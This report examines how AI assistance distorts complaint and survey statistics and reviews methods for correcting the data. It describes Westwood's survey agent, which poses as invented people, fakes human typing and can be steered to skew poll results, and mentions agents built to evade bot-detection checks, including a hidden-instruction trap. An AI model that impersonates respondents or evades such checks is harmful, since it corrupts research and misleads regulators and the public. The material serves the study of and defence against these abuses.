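The classifier's sensitivity is the share of genuine reports that it recognises, 430 ÷ 450 or 95.6%. Its specificity is the share of spurious reports that it recognises, 400 ÷ 550 or 72.7%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 that uses these two rates:

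**true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the million reports, this gives (0.60 + 0.727 − 1) ÷ (0.956 + 0.727 − 1), or 47.9%. The formula estimates the true share from the labelled share by reversing the effect of labelling errors. The share of text that an AI detector flags is related to the true share of AI-assisted text in the same way.

The correction is less reliable when the classifier is less accurate. The formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. The formula divides any mistake in the error rates by J, so a small J turns a small mistake into a large one. When J is 0, the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

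A classifier that misses most of what it looks for can also give false reassurance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that found only about a fifth of the defect patterns in an AI agent's conversations and, in one case, reported no defects. Correcting a flag rate of zero still gives zero, however many defects there are.

The formula also works only if the error rates from the audit apply to every report. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two peer reviewers made similar points. The researchers measured their classifier's errors on a set built around AI-written reviews, then applied the correction to pairs of human reviewers as well. They call it a "plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates carry over. A regulator that audited mostly unassisted complaints and applied the error rates to AI-assisted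 ones would be making the same kind of assumption.

There is good evidence that wording alone can change a classifier's answer. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite CFPB complaints in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style.

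Priest also tested rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision, as a possible repair. For one system, this reduced the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between social classes by 87%, and the system remained about as sensitive to facts. But it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make decisions on individual complaints more consistent. Rewriting can also change the facts. Of two AI models that checked rewritten complaints, one found important changes in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%.

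### Adding the error found in an audit

Prediction-powered inference uses the same audit differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the classifier's average over all the reports and subtract its average error in the audit sample:

**estimate = classifier's average over all reports − average of (classifier − truth) in the audit**

The classifier labelled 58% of the audited reports genuine, but 45% were, so its average error was 13 percentage points. Subtracting that from 60% gives 47%, or about 470,000 genuine reports.

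The 95% margin of error is:

**1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ audited reports + variance of the labels ÷ all reports)**

Each of the 150 false positives counts as an error of +1, each of the 20 false negatives as −1, and the rest as 0. The variance of the errors is therefore 0.17 − 0.13², or 0.153, and the variance of the labels is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.153 ÷ 1,000 + 0.24 ÷ 1,000,000), which is about 2.4 points.

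The audit alone would have given an estimate of 45%. Prediction-powered inference raises this to 47% because, by chance, the classifier labelled a slightly smaller share of the audited reports as genuine than of the full million.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that if the classifier's labels are inaccurate, the original method can have a wider margin of error than the audit alone. The newer version therefore multiplies the adjustment by a number, λ, that depends on how well the labels match the truth. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the audit, and if it is 1, the estimate is the same as the original method's. In this example the best value is about 0.69.

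| Method | Estimated genuine share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 60% | ±0.1 points |
| Audit alone | 45% | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 47.9% | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 47% | ±2.4 points |
| PPI++ | 46.4% | ±2.2 points |

Using the classifier alone gives by far the smallest margin of error but the worst estimate, because a sample of a million reports removes almost all the random error and none of the classifier's bias. Prediction-powered inference narrows the audit's margin of error as much as auditing another 600 reports would.

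Rogan–Gladen does no better here than the audit alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same in a real test in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they used seven language models to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the same number of human judgments alone.

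### When reports change after the audit

Audits are slow, so a regulator may want to keep using last year's error rates. Whether this works depends on what has changed since then. The table applies the audit above to three possible situations a few months later, ignoring random error.

| Change since the audit | True genuine share | Classifier's share | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
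|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 58% | 45% | 45% |
| Genuine share falls | 30% | 47.8% | 30% | 34.8% |
| Spurious reports become more convincing | 45% | 65% | 55.3% | 52% |

In the second situation, the classifier still recognises the same share of each kind of report, so Rogan–Gladen remains correct. Prediction-powered inference still subtracts the old 13 points, which is now too few because there are more spurious reports for the classifier to get wrong. Lee and colleagues showed this difference in simulations.

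In the third case, assistants have helped people write more convincing spurious reports, so the classifier accepts 40% of spurious reports instead of 27%. Both methods overestimate the genuine share, and Rogan–Gladen is further off because it divides the error by J. This case is probably the more important one for AI-assisted reports, since an assistant can change the evidence that a classifier relies on.

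Comparisons between groups are even easier to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a single set of error rates is used to compare two AI models' test scores. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Sharing error rates despite such a difference can make the worse model appear better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true difference in scores. In a simulation where the two values of J differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one. A regulator that compares AI-assisted complaints with others, or this year's complaints with last year's, should therefore measure error rates separately for each group.

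### Estimating events from two channels

Even a perfect count of genuine reports omits everyone who stayed silent. Capture–recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals, estimates the missing events from the overlap between two channels:

**total events = reports in channel A × reports in channel B ÷ reports in both**

Suppose a bank's customers send 400 genuine reports to a regulator and 300 to an ombudsman, and 60 events appear in both. The regulator received reports of 60 of the ombudsman's 300 events, or 20%. If it also received reports of 20% of all events, there were 400 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000 events in total. The two channels together recorded 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 of them, so 1,360 went unreported.

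Researchers have used the method to estimate how many workplace injuries go unreported. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* matched 70,063 injuries in one register with 44,075 in another. It found 31,189 in both and estimated that about 13,500 more were in neither. Workers in insecure jobs were 50% more likely to have an injury go unreported, which a simple count could not have shown.

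The calculation works only if reporting to one channel makes a person neither more nor less likely to report to the other. An assistant that offers to "send this to the ombudsman too" breaks that condition. If the channels still receive 400 and 300 reports but share 150, the estimate falls to 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800, although there are still 2,000 events. An assistant that sends each user to whichever channel seems best would reduce the overlap, and with only 20 shared reports the estimate would rise to 6,000.

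Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the regulator recognised only 40 of the original 60 shared events, perhaps because an assistant had worded two reports of the same event differently, it would estimate 3,000 events instead of 2,000.

People passed cases between channels long before AI. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured", because when the police refer someone for treatment, the treatment service hasn't found that person independently. They examined records of 192,551 people in England with serious drug problems, drawn from treatment, arrests and probation. Four statistical models that fitted the data perfectly gave estimated totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Researchers couldn't tell from the data which total was right, so they needed to know how the services referred people to each other. A regulator would similarly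 need to know how often AI assistants file the same case in two places, which the companies that run them could measure.

If the regulator has only a rough idea of how strongly the two sets of reports are linked, it can report a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops methods for this. In the example with 150 shared reports, suppose that people who told the regulator are *k* times as likely as other victims to tell the ombudsman. The number of events is then 400 + 400*k*. If *k* could be anything from 1 to 5, the range is 800 to 2,400, which is wide but includes the true figure of 2,000.

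A better repair is to replace one channel with a random sample, so that no assistant can affect who is in it. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues call this sample an anchor stream in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). They used hospitals' reports and a random sample of 200 patients' medical records to estimate how many breast cancers had returned among patients in Atlanta.

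Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers, 400 of whom have made a genuine report. Investigators check 2,000 customers at random, 8 of whom have already reported. Among the other 1,992, they find 32 unreported events. Each of those 1,992 customers represents 50 of the 99,600 who never reported, so there are about 1,600 unreported events and 2,000 in total. The margin of error is about 550 events either way. The estimate would still be right if an assistant doubled the number of reports, provided the investigators could recognise an event.

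### Comparison series and sudden breaks

Many regulators can't identify the same event in two channels, but they may still be able to compare their reports with a series that people have little incentive to inflate. For example, the CFPB's credit reporting complaints, which rose by 182% in 2025, could be compared with its complaints about mortgage payments, which rose by 8%. If everything that affected mortgage complaints had affected credit reporting complaints equally, something else would have increased credit reporting complaints 2.6-fold (2.82 ÷ 1.08).

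A series of all complaints outside credit reporting would be larger but worse, because it would include the scripted complaints about Cash App and Zelle and many disputes over debts on credit reports.

Comparing the two series removes only the distortion they share, so the comparison will be biased if assistants affect them differently. If assistants raised the reporting rate by 50% for credit reports and by 10% for mortgages, credit reporting complaints would rise 36% relative to mortgage complaints, even with no change in harm or fraud.

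A test for sudden breaks can show when a series changed. Suppose a regulator normally receives 1,000 reports a week, with a standard deviation of 50. If a new complaint-filing feature raised this to 1,200 overnight, the jump of four standard deviations would be obvious. A gradual rise would be harder to detect. If the feature added 10 more reports each week, the expected count would take 16 weeks to pass an alarm threshold of 1,150.

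A cumulative sum test is faster. Each week it adds the number of reports above 1,025 to a running total, or subtracts any shortfall, stopping at zero. With an alarm set at 250, it would detect the same rise in week 10, ignoring random variation. But if the regulator kept updating its estimate of a normal week, a slow rise could become part of that estimate and never trigger the alarm.

Neither test can distinguish a change in harm from a change in the reporting rate. To do that, the regulator needs a record of when it changed its form, when assistants gained new features and when anything else happened that could have affected reporting. If the comparison series also breaks in the same week, a change to the form is a more likely cause than a new kind of fraud.

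### Why discarding AI-assisted reports is a poor correction

Discarding every report that an AI detector flags would be simpler, but detectors vary widely in quality. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The share of manuscripts wrongly flagged as AI ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. After professional editors corrected the manuscripts, one detector's error rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%.

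The best commercial detectors are much more accurate than open-source ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages by well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. But the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages in which AI models imitated a particular author's style.

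Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, if 800,000 of the million reports were written without AI, nearly 5,000 could be wrongly discarded. Complaints are also often shorter than Epoch AI's 500-word passages, and few complainants are professional writers.

AI-text detectors can make more errors on some groups' writing than on others'. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector from 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap remained when all the posts were cut to 300 words (1.7% against 1.2%). The detector is old and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic, so this is only weak evidence about current tools.

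Using AI can even make a person's writing less likely to be flagged by a detector. Liang found that seven early detectors flagged fewer essays by non-native speakers after ChatGPT had improved the vocabulary. A filter based on such a detector would be more likely to reject a complaint that someone struggled to write alone than one written with AI help.

Filters also treat AI-written text differently from text that AI has only polished. In tests on peer reviews, the detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged 90% to 100% of AI-written reviews but at most 3% of those that people wrote and AI polished. This may suit a journal that allows polishing, but a regulator using the detector would discard reports from victims who had a chatbot write the whole letter, perhaps because they could not write it themselves, and keep those from confident writers.

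Even a perfect detector of AI assistance would not separate genuine reports from spurious ones, because some AI-assisted reports are genuine, as curl's recent vulnerability reports show. Suppose that 200,000 of the regulator's million reports are AI-assisted, and that 30% of those are genuine, compared with 51.25% of the rest. Discarding the AI-assisted reports would raise the genuine share from 47% to 51.25%, but it would remove 60,000 genuine reports and leave 390,000 spurious ones.

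The filter would also distort comparisons between places. Liang and colleagues estimated that in early to mid-2024 AI wrote 29.2% of the text of CFPB complaints from Arkansas and 2.6% from West Virginia. Some of that gap is probably chance, since the smaller states sent few complaints. But if a filter removed those shares of complaints, Arkansas would seem to have 27% fewer problems relative to West Virginia than before. The filter would also remove a larger share of complaints from areas with fewer graduates, where people used slightly more AI.

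A detector is more useful for organising the audit. The regulator could draw separate random samples from flagged and unflagged reports, measure the classifier's errors in each, and weight the results by the size of each group. In the example, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 51.25% gives the correct 47%. If the flagged share later doubled, the regulator could change the weights, but would still have to check whether the reports in each group had changed. A few detector errors would make the estimate less precise, but would not exclude anyone's report.

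### Slow audits and silent victims

Every correction that uses an audit depends on investigators finding out what happened. Suppose they can't decide 100 of the 1,000 cases, because a bank has deleted its records or the only evidence is a phone call. The audit's result could then vary by up to 10 percentage points depending on how many of those cases are genuine, far more than the 2.4-point margin of error. Leaving out the undecided cases would help only if they resembled the decided ones, but complicated frauds probably take longer to resolve than simple billing errors.

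True labels can also arrive too late to be useful. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives each record a date on which its true label becomes available, and allows for labels that never arrive. A model can learn only from the labels it has received, while the data continue to change. ARGO could correct its flu estimates every week because the CDC's figures came after only a short delay, but an investigation of a disputed debt may take months.

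Suppose spurious reports become more convincing, and the share of them that the classifier wrongly accepts rises by 2 percentage points a month. After six months, prediction-powered inference based on the old audit would overestimate the genuine share by 6.6 points, and Rogan–Gladen by 9.7. Auditing 10,000 reports instead of 1,000 would have reduced the old audit's margin of error to about 0.8 points but left the bias unchanged. A regulator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from small, frequent audits than from one large one.

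Victims who never report remain the hardest to count. If 470,000 reports are genuine, there were 9.4 million events at a reporting rate of 5% and 2.35 million at 20%, and auditing the reports can't show which rate is closer to the truth. Capture–recapture requires every victim to have some chance of appearing in both channels, so it misses people who don't know they were cheated or are too frightened to tell anyone. To count them, the regulator has to look for harm among people who haven't reported any.

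## Designing data collection that withstands AI assistance

A regulator that can't fully correct its complaint data may be able to collect better data. The less a method depends on what people write or choose to do, the less an AI assistant can distort the results. The table gives rough ratings.

| Method | What the result depends on | Speed | Cost | Privacy | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
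| Wastewater testing | The laboratory | Days | Low per person | High, because a sample mixes a whole district | Homes without a sewer connection |
| Clinics that test a fixed sample | Who sees a doctor | About a week | Moderate | Patients give a swab | People who stay at home |
| Random inspections | The inspectors | Months | High | Inspectors see customers' records | Unregistered businesses |
| Surveys by random address | Who agrees to answer, and how | Weeks | High | The researcher knows the address | People who ignore the letter or have no address |
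| Open online surveys | Who signs up, and how they answer | Days | Low | Can be anonymous | People who aren't online |
| Complaint forms | Who complains, and how | Same day | Low | Depends on identity checks | Everyone who stays silent |

### Measurements that bypass behaviour

People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed traces of it when they use the toilet. A laboratory can measure the amount in a sewer even if nobody in the district has searched for their symptoms, seen a doctor or taken a test.

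*When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* compares wastewater in Munich with official case numbers from April 2020 to April 2025. Waves of infection appeared in both at the same time. But after the authorities suspended mandatory testing, the amount of virus in the wastewater per reported case showed that the official numbers no longer reflected actual infections. A rule change lowered the reporting rate in Munich, but the same comparison could reveal a drop caused by AI assistants.

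Official data can also disappear when reporting rules change. In May 2023, the US government lost its power to make laboratories submit COVID-19 results, and hospitals' duty to report ended a year later, according to *Comparing wastewater-based and case-based Rt estimates of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Georgia*.

The accuracy of wastewater testing varies from place to place. In *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024*, the tests had a sensitivity of 95.9% and agreed with weekly clinical results 87.1% of the time. The sensitivity is less impressive because the wastewater contained the virus on 81% of the days sampled, and a test that was always positive would have a sensitivity of 100%. The amount of virus correlated moderately with the number of cases (0.59). Wastewater did not always give early warning, since one peak came eight days after the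 peak in clinical cases.

*Wastewater-Based Surveillance of Respiratory Viruses in the SARS-CoV-2 Post-Pandemic Period in Mexico* found little correlation between the virus in wastewater and hospital admissions. The wastewater data may still have been accurate, because immunity can keep people out of hospital while the virus spreads as widely as before. To know how many people are seriously ill, agencies still need hospital data, which *Association between SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater and COVID-19 hospitalizations in three countries, 2022–2024* describes as more stable than case counts.

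Some viruses are also harder to detect. *A One-Year Wastewater-Based Surveillance Study of the Main Human Respiratory Viruses* found no influenza in a Spanish city's wastewater during the pandemic. Flu had fallen by more than 99% nationally, but the paper also suggests that wastewater tests can detect flu only when it is fairly common.

Even a wastewater series can have artificial breaks. The Munich laboratory switched to a test that was better at detecting low levels of virus, especially in summer. An analyst who didn't know about the switch could mistake the extra detections for a summer outbreak.

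Data from clinics that test a fixed share of patients depend more on behaviour. Suppose these clinics swab every tenth patient with a cough. Doctors can't distort the results by choosing whom to test, but patients still decide whether to come. If 100 people with flu and 200 with other coughs normally come, about 33% of the swabs are positive. An assistant that persuaded half of each group to rest at home would halve the number of visits but leave the positive share at about 33%. If it persuaded half of the flu patients and nobody else, the share would fall to 20% even though just as many people had flu.

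A consumer agency can similarly inspect businesses at random instead of following complaints. If inspectors examined 400 randomly chosen lenders and found that 20 overcharged their customers, they could estimate that 5% of all lenders do so, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But if only one lender in 1,000 were running a serious fraud, 400 inspections would find none about two-thirds of the time, so the agency would still need complaints to find rare offenders.

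Many harms leave no physical trace, and some leave no useful record either. A payment to a romance scammer appears in the bank's records but looks like any other transfer. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the only record may be a private conversation. Finding out how common such harms are usually requires asking people about them.

### An AI agent that answers surveys

Survey answers don't affect anyone's refund, but researchers often pay people to respond, so an AI agent that completes surveys can earn money.

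Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys. One part reads the survey, including any audio and images, and enters answers with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It is given an invented age, income, education, home state and political party, and keeps its earlier answers in memory. Its instructions are about 500 words long and don't cover individual questions.

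Westwood tested the agent on 20 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. The agent answered as 300 invented people and passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, and it declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN. Each survey cost about $0.05 to complete, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

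The agent could also manipulate results. After Westwood added one sentence forbidding answers negative toward China, the share of responses naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the end of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed the leader in any of them. So few would have been enough because the race was very close, but surveys of rare harms are just as easy to distort. If 2% of 1,600 people had lost money to a scam, adding 32 fake victims would roughly double the estimate.

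To save time, Westwood generated the answers without the part of the agent that types and moves the mouse. The 99.8% figure therefore shows that the answers were convincing, but it doesn't show that the agent could get past a survey company's checks on typing, devices and account history.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make a similar objection. They distinguish a person who uses AI for some answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that maintains an account on a survey platform without human help. Westwood demonstrated only the agent that is given a link, and maintaining an account is much harder. One member of the group works for Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and another used to advise it.

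Evidence that agents had already entered real studies was also weaker than it first seemed. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges that the signs of bots its research team had reported in Prolific data did not establish that bots were present.

### How common AI answers are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of survey platforms so far, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 AI-detection checks on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. Five of the checks caught many agents and hardly any people. One of these looks for typing that is unnaturally fast or regular, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only software would read.

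Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five tests. Because 2.4% of the people tested in person also failed, the last column shows figures corrected for false alarms with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The correction assumes that the tests catch every agent.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test | Corrected estimate |
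|---|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The corrected figures could still be too high, because people at home may look up answers or paste text, which the tests can misclassify as AI use. They could be too low if better agents passed the tests. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that they never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey when the survey paid $1. That cost may not deter people for long, since running a model of a given ability tends to become cheaper.

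Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own researchers looked for AI agents and flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Their detector made no mistakes on 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones. Westwood declined to join the study, pointing out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't test its detector. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from older scripted bots, since the chatbots the team tested outperformed people on nearly all measures.

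People can also take the survey themselves and ask a chatbot for help. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. They found that participants had used ChatGPT's help in 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The rate did not detectably rise over that period. The true share could be higher because 76.5% of the people who shared their histories also used other AI services more than once a month. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, since not everyone there uses ChatGPT weekly.

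Higher figures tend to come from particular tasks or platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They found AI-written answers to open questions from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. The studies measured different things, but all three that covered MTurk found it much worse than Prolific. An average for online surveys would therefore be of little use for planning one.

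AI-assisted survey responses may become harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors easily recognised simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues worked better, although specific instructions can help an agent avoid each one.

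### Panels recruited by random address

Survey data can be bad even without AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analyses a 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed up online. Of these, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that the researchers had made up.

People who say yes to everything are especially damaging in surveys of rare harms. Suppose 2% of adults have been victims of a certain scam, and 6% of respondents are bogus. If half of the bogus respondents claim to be victims, the measured rate will be 0.94 × 2% + 0.06 × 50%, or about 4.9%. Questions about the space station would catch many of these people, but they wouldn't catch an agent like Westwood's.

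A safer method is to choose the respondents instead of letting people volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes a panel recruited by sending letters to addresses picked at random from a list of all US homes. Nobody can sign up uninvited, and each member has only one account, so a fraudster can't create a hundred. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average and earn about $11 for each, so a dishonest member could make about $22 a month with AI. On open platforms, five fake accounts that each completed 200 surveys a day at $1 could make $30,000 a month. Westwood also thinks that address-based sampling is probably immune to such manipulation.

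Members of an address-based panel can still ask a chatbot for help, and AI agents can't be ruled out completely. The larger weakness is that few people take part. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a survey of 3,488 people, which accounts for people who declined to join the panel, left it or skipped the survey. The margin of error of 1.8 percentage points reflects only chance, not differences between people who answer and people who don't. If 10% of adults were scam victims but victims were half as likely as others to take part, the survey would find a rate of only 5.3%, unless weighting corrected for the difference.

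Such a survey is also too small to track a rare harm closely. If 2% of 3,488 people were victims, the estimate would rest on about 70 victims, too few to detect a 10% rise. A regulator could run an expensive address-based survey once a year to check the level of harm and rely on complaints for faster updates. The polling firm SSRS describes a related approach of collecting a random sample alongside an open one to help find bad data in the open sample.

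### Identity checks and anonymous reports

A regulator can't choose who complains, but it can change the complaint form. Checking identity and limiting the number of complaints per person should stop a business from filing hundreds under invented names. The CFPB's phone checks are a mild version of these measures.

Limits might work because a few people can account for most AI-assisted submissions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 people made 64% of these submissions, and leaving those 21 people out reduced the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%. If bulk complaints are as concentrated, a limit of ten complaints a year would affect few ordinary people. But it would also stop a debt adviser who files for clients, unless advisers could register separately.

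But identity checks can make data worse. In the survey that Mercer analyses, 49% of respondents agreed to give a name and address. Pew found 73% of them in a national voter file and discarded everyone else, which left 36% of the sample. The share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions then rose from 7% to 12%. People who had refused to identify themselves were more trustworthy by this measure, since only 3% of them had answered that way. Some bogus respondents had given details that matched a real voter but may not have been their own.

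Unlike paid respondents, most complainants want a reply and expect to give their name. But an identity check could still lower the share of genuine reports if honest people worry more about their privacy than fraudsters do. Suppose a regulator receives 600 genuine and 400 spurious reports. If the check deters half of the genuine reporters and a tenth of the spurious ones, 300 genuine and 360 spurious reports remain, and the genuine share falls from 60% to 45%. Westwood adds that a verified person can still let an AI complete the form.

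Anonymity matters most when the harm is embarrassing or reporting it is dangerous, such as when the victim works for the offender. Ng (2025) notes that anonymous online surveys help researchers learn about stigmatised behaviour, but that easy entry invites fraud. Requiring verification for every report would also disadvantage people without a phone or identity documents.

A regulator could require identification from people who want to recover their money, but accept anonymous reports from people who only want to warn it. If it published the two totals separately, a flood of fake anonymous reports wouldn't distort the count of verified ones. It could investigate a sample of the anonymous reports to estimate how many were genuine. There seems to be no published trial of this arrangement for consumer complaints.

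### What the form should record

Structured fields for the date, the amount and the company give an assistant less room to change the meaning of a complaint, and investigators can check the entries against the company's records. But people can still use AI to fill them in. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, more than half of the assisted submissions included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which a detector for open-ended text would not screen. Fixed categories can also hide a new kind of harm, so the form still needs a box for free text.

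The form could ask whether AI helped, but many people who used it will probably say no. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers, 11.3% said they had ever used AI on a study. About 63% of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as in the donated histories, at least 43% of all the workers should have said yes.

Embarrassment may not explain this gap. The researchers gave other workers lists of statements and asked only how many were true, so that nobody had to admit to using AI. The result, 14.2%, was not significantly higher. Some people may have forgotten a single exchange with a chatbot or thought it didn't count. A regulator should therefore ask about the complaint the person has just written, not about AI use in general, and promise that the answer won't affect the case. People who submitted reports to the curl project soon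 stopped admitting to AI use, probably because they expected worse treatment.

Asking people to avoid AI may also work. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI appeared to use it. Fewer than 10% of those who weren't asked seemed to use it, so the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste reduced AI use on MTurk but made the answers worse. A complaint form that discouraged AI would also take help away from people who struggle to write.

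A better option might be to let people use an assistant but keep their original account alongside the polished one. Someone could type rough notes or record a voice message, and the assistant could draft the complaint from that. Investigators would read the clear version, and analysts would have the person's own words, including signs of distress that polishing can remove. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that some survey software already accepts voice recordings in place of typed text.

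California already requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, but nobody seems to have tested a similar rule for complaints. A complainant's original account may include details about other people or an illness that the complainant would rather leave out, so providing it should be optional and the company shouldn't receive it automatically. AI can also write rough notes or imitate a voice, so an original account is more useful for clarifying what an honest complainant meant than for judging whether someone is honest.

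### Running old and new forms together

Every improvement to a form makes the reports collected after the change not directly comparable with those collected before it. To link the two sets, a regulator can run both forms for a while and randomly assign each person to one.

Suppose that over 12 weeks equal numbers of people open the old and new forms, and 6,000 submit a report on the old one and 4,800 on the new one. The new form produces 0.8 times as many reports, with a margin of error of about 4%. If the regulator later receives 880 reports a week on the new form, it can divide by 0.8 to get 1,100 on the old scale. If the old total was 1,000 a week, reports have risen by 10%, although the raw figures show a fall of 12%.

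An audit of both groups would also show how many genuine and spurious reports the new form prevented. If 45% of the old reports and 50% of the new ones were genuine, the old form produced 2,700 genuine reports and the new one 2,400. The new form would then have removed 900 spurious reports and 300 genuine ones, and the regulator could decide whether that trade-off was acceptable.

The ratio of 0.8 won't stay correct if people continue to adopt assistants, because a longer form deters people less when an agent fills it in. The regulator could keep a random 5% of people on the old form permanently and recalculate the ratio each year. It would also have to stop people from reloading the page until they got the easier form. Random assignment is well understood, but there seem to be no published examples of regulators using it to measure how AI assistance affects complaints.

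### Access to companies' data

AI companies could explain many changes in complaints and searches if they shared more of what they know. Some of the rules for this already exist, mainly in the EU:

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to large platforms' internal data for approved researchers in the EU | In force; early use |
| The same access to ChatGPT's search service | Starts in January 2027 |
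| A UK framework for access to social media data | Proposal |
| Yearly outside audits of large platforms' safeguards in the EU | In force |
| Outside audits of AI companies' counts of harmful conversations | Idea only |
| Records of changes to data that researchers receive in the EU | Required |
| Public logs of changes to AI products | Idea only |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or children. Article 40(12) covers data that are already public. According to the European Commission, companies can suggest how to provide access to internal data, but the national regulator decides.

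DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes an application for TikTok data that researchers submitted when the portal opened on 28 October 2025. Almost four months later, they learned that they had failed five of seven criteria, including proof that they were independent of commercial interests. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

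Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is now using this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. Researchers could use similar data to correct health monitoring that counts website visits.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings it under Article 40 from January 2027. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. It is unclear how far the duties will extend to ordinary conversations, though Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a related system. This matters to anyone who wants to check OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, because many of those users' conversations may not involve a web search.

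Researchers have fewer options outside the EU. A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data, and it proposed steps towards a secure access system (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Even in the EU, the access process takes months, so it can't support a weekly nowcast. It is better suited to checking a company's published figures.

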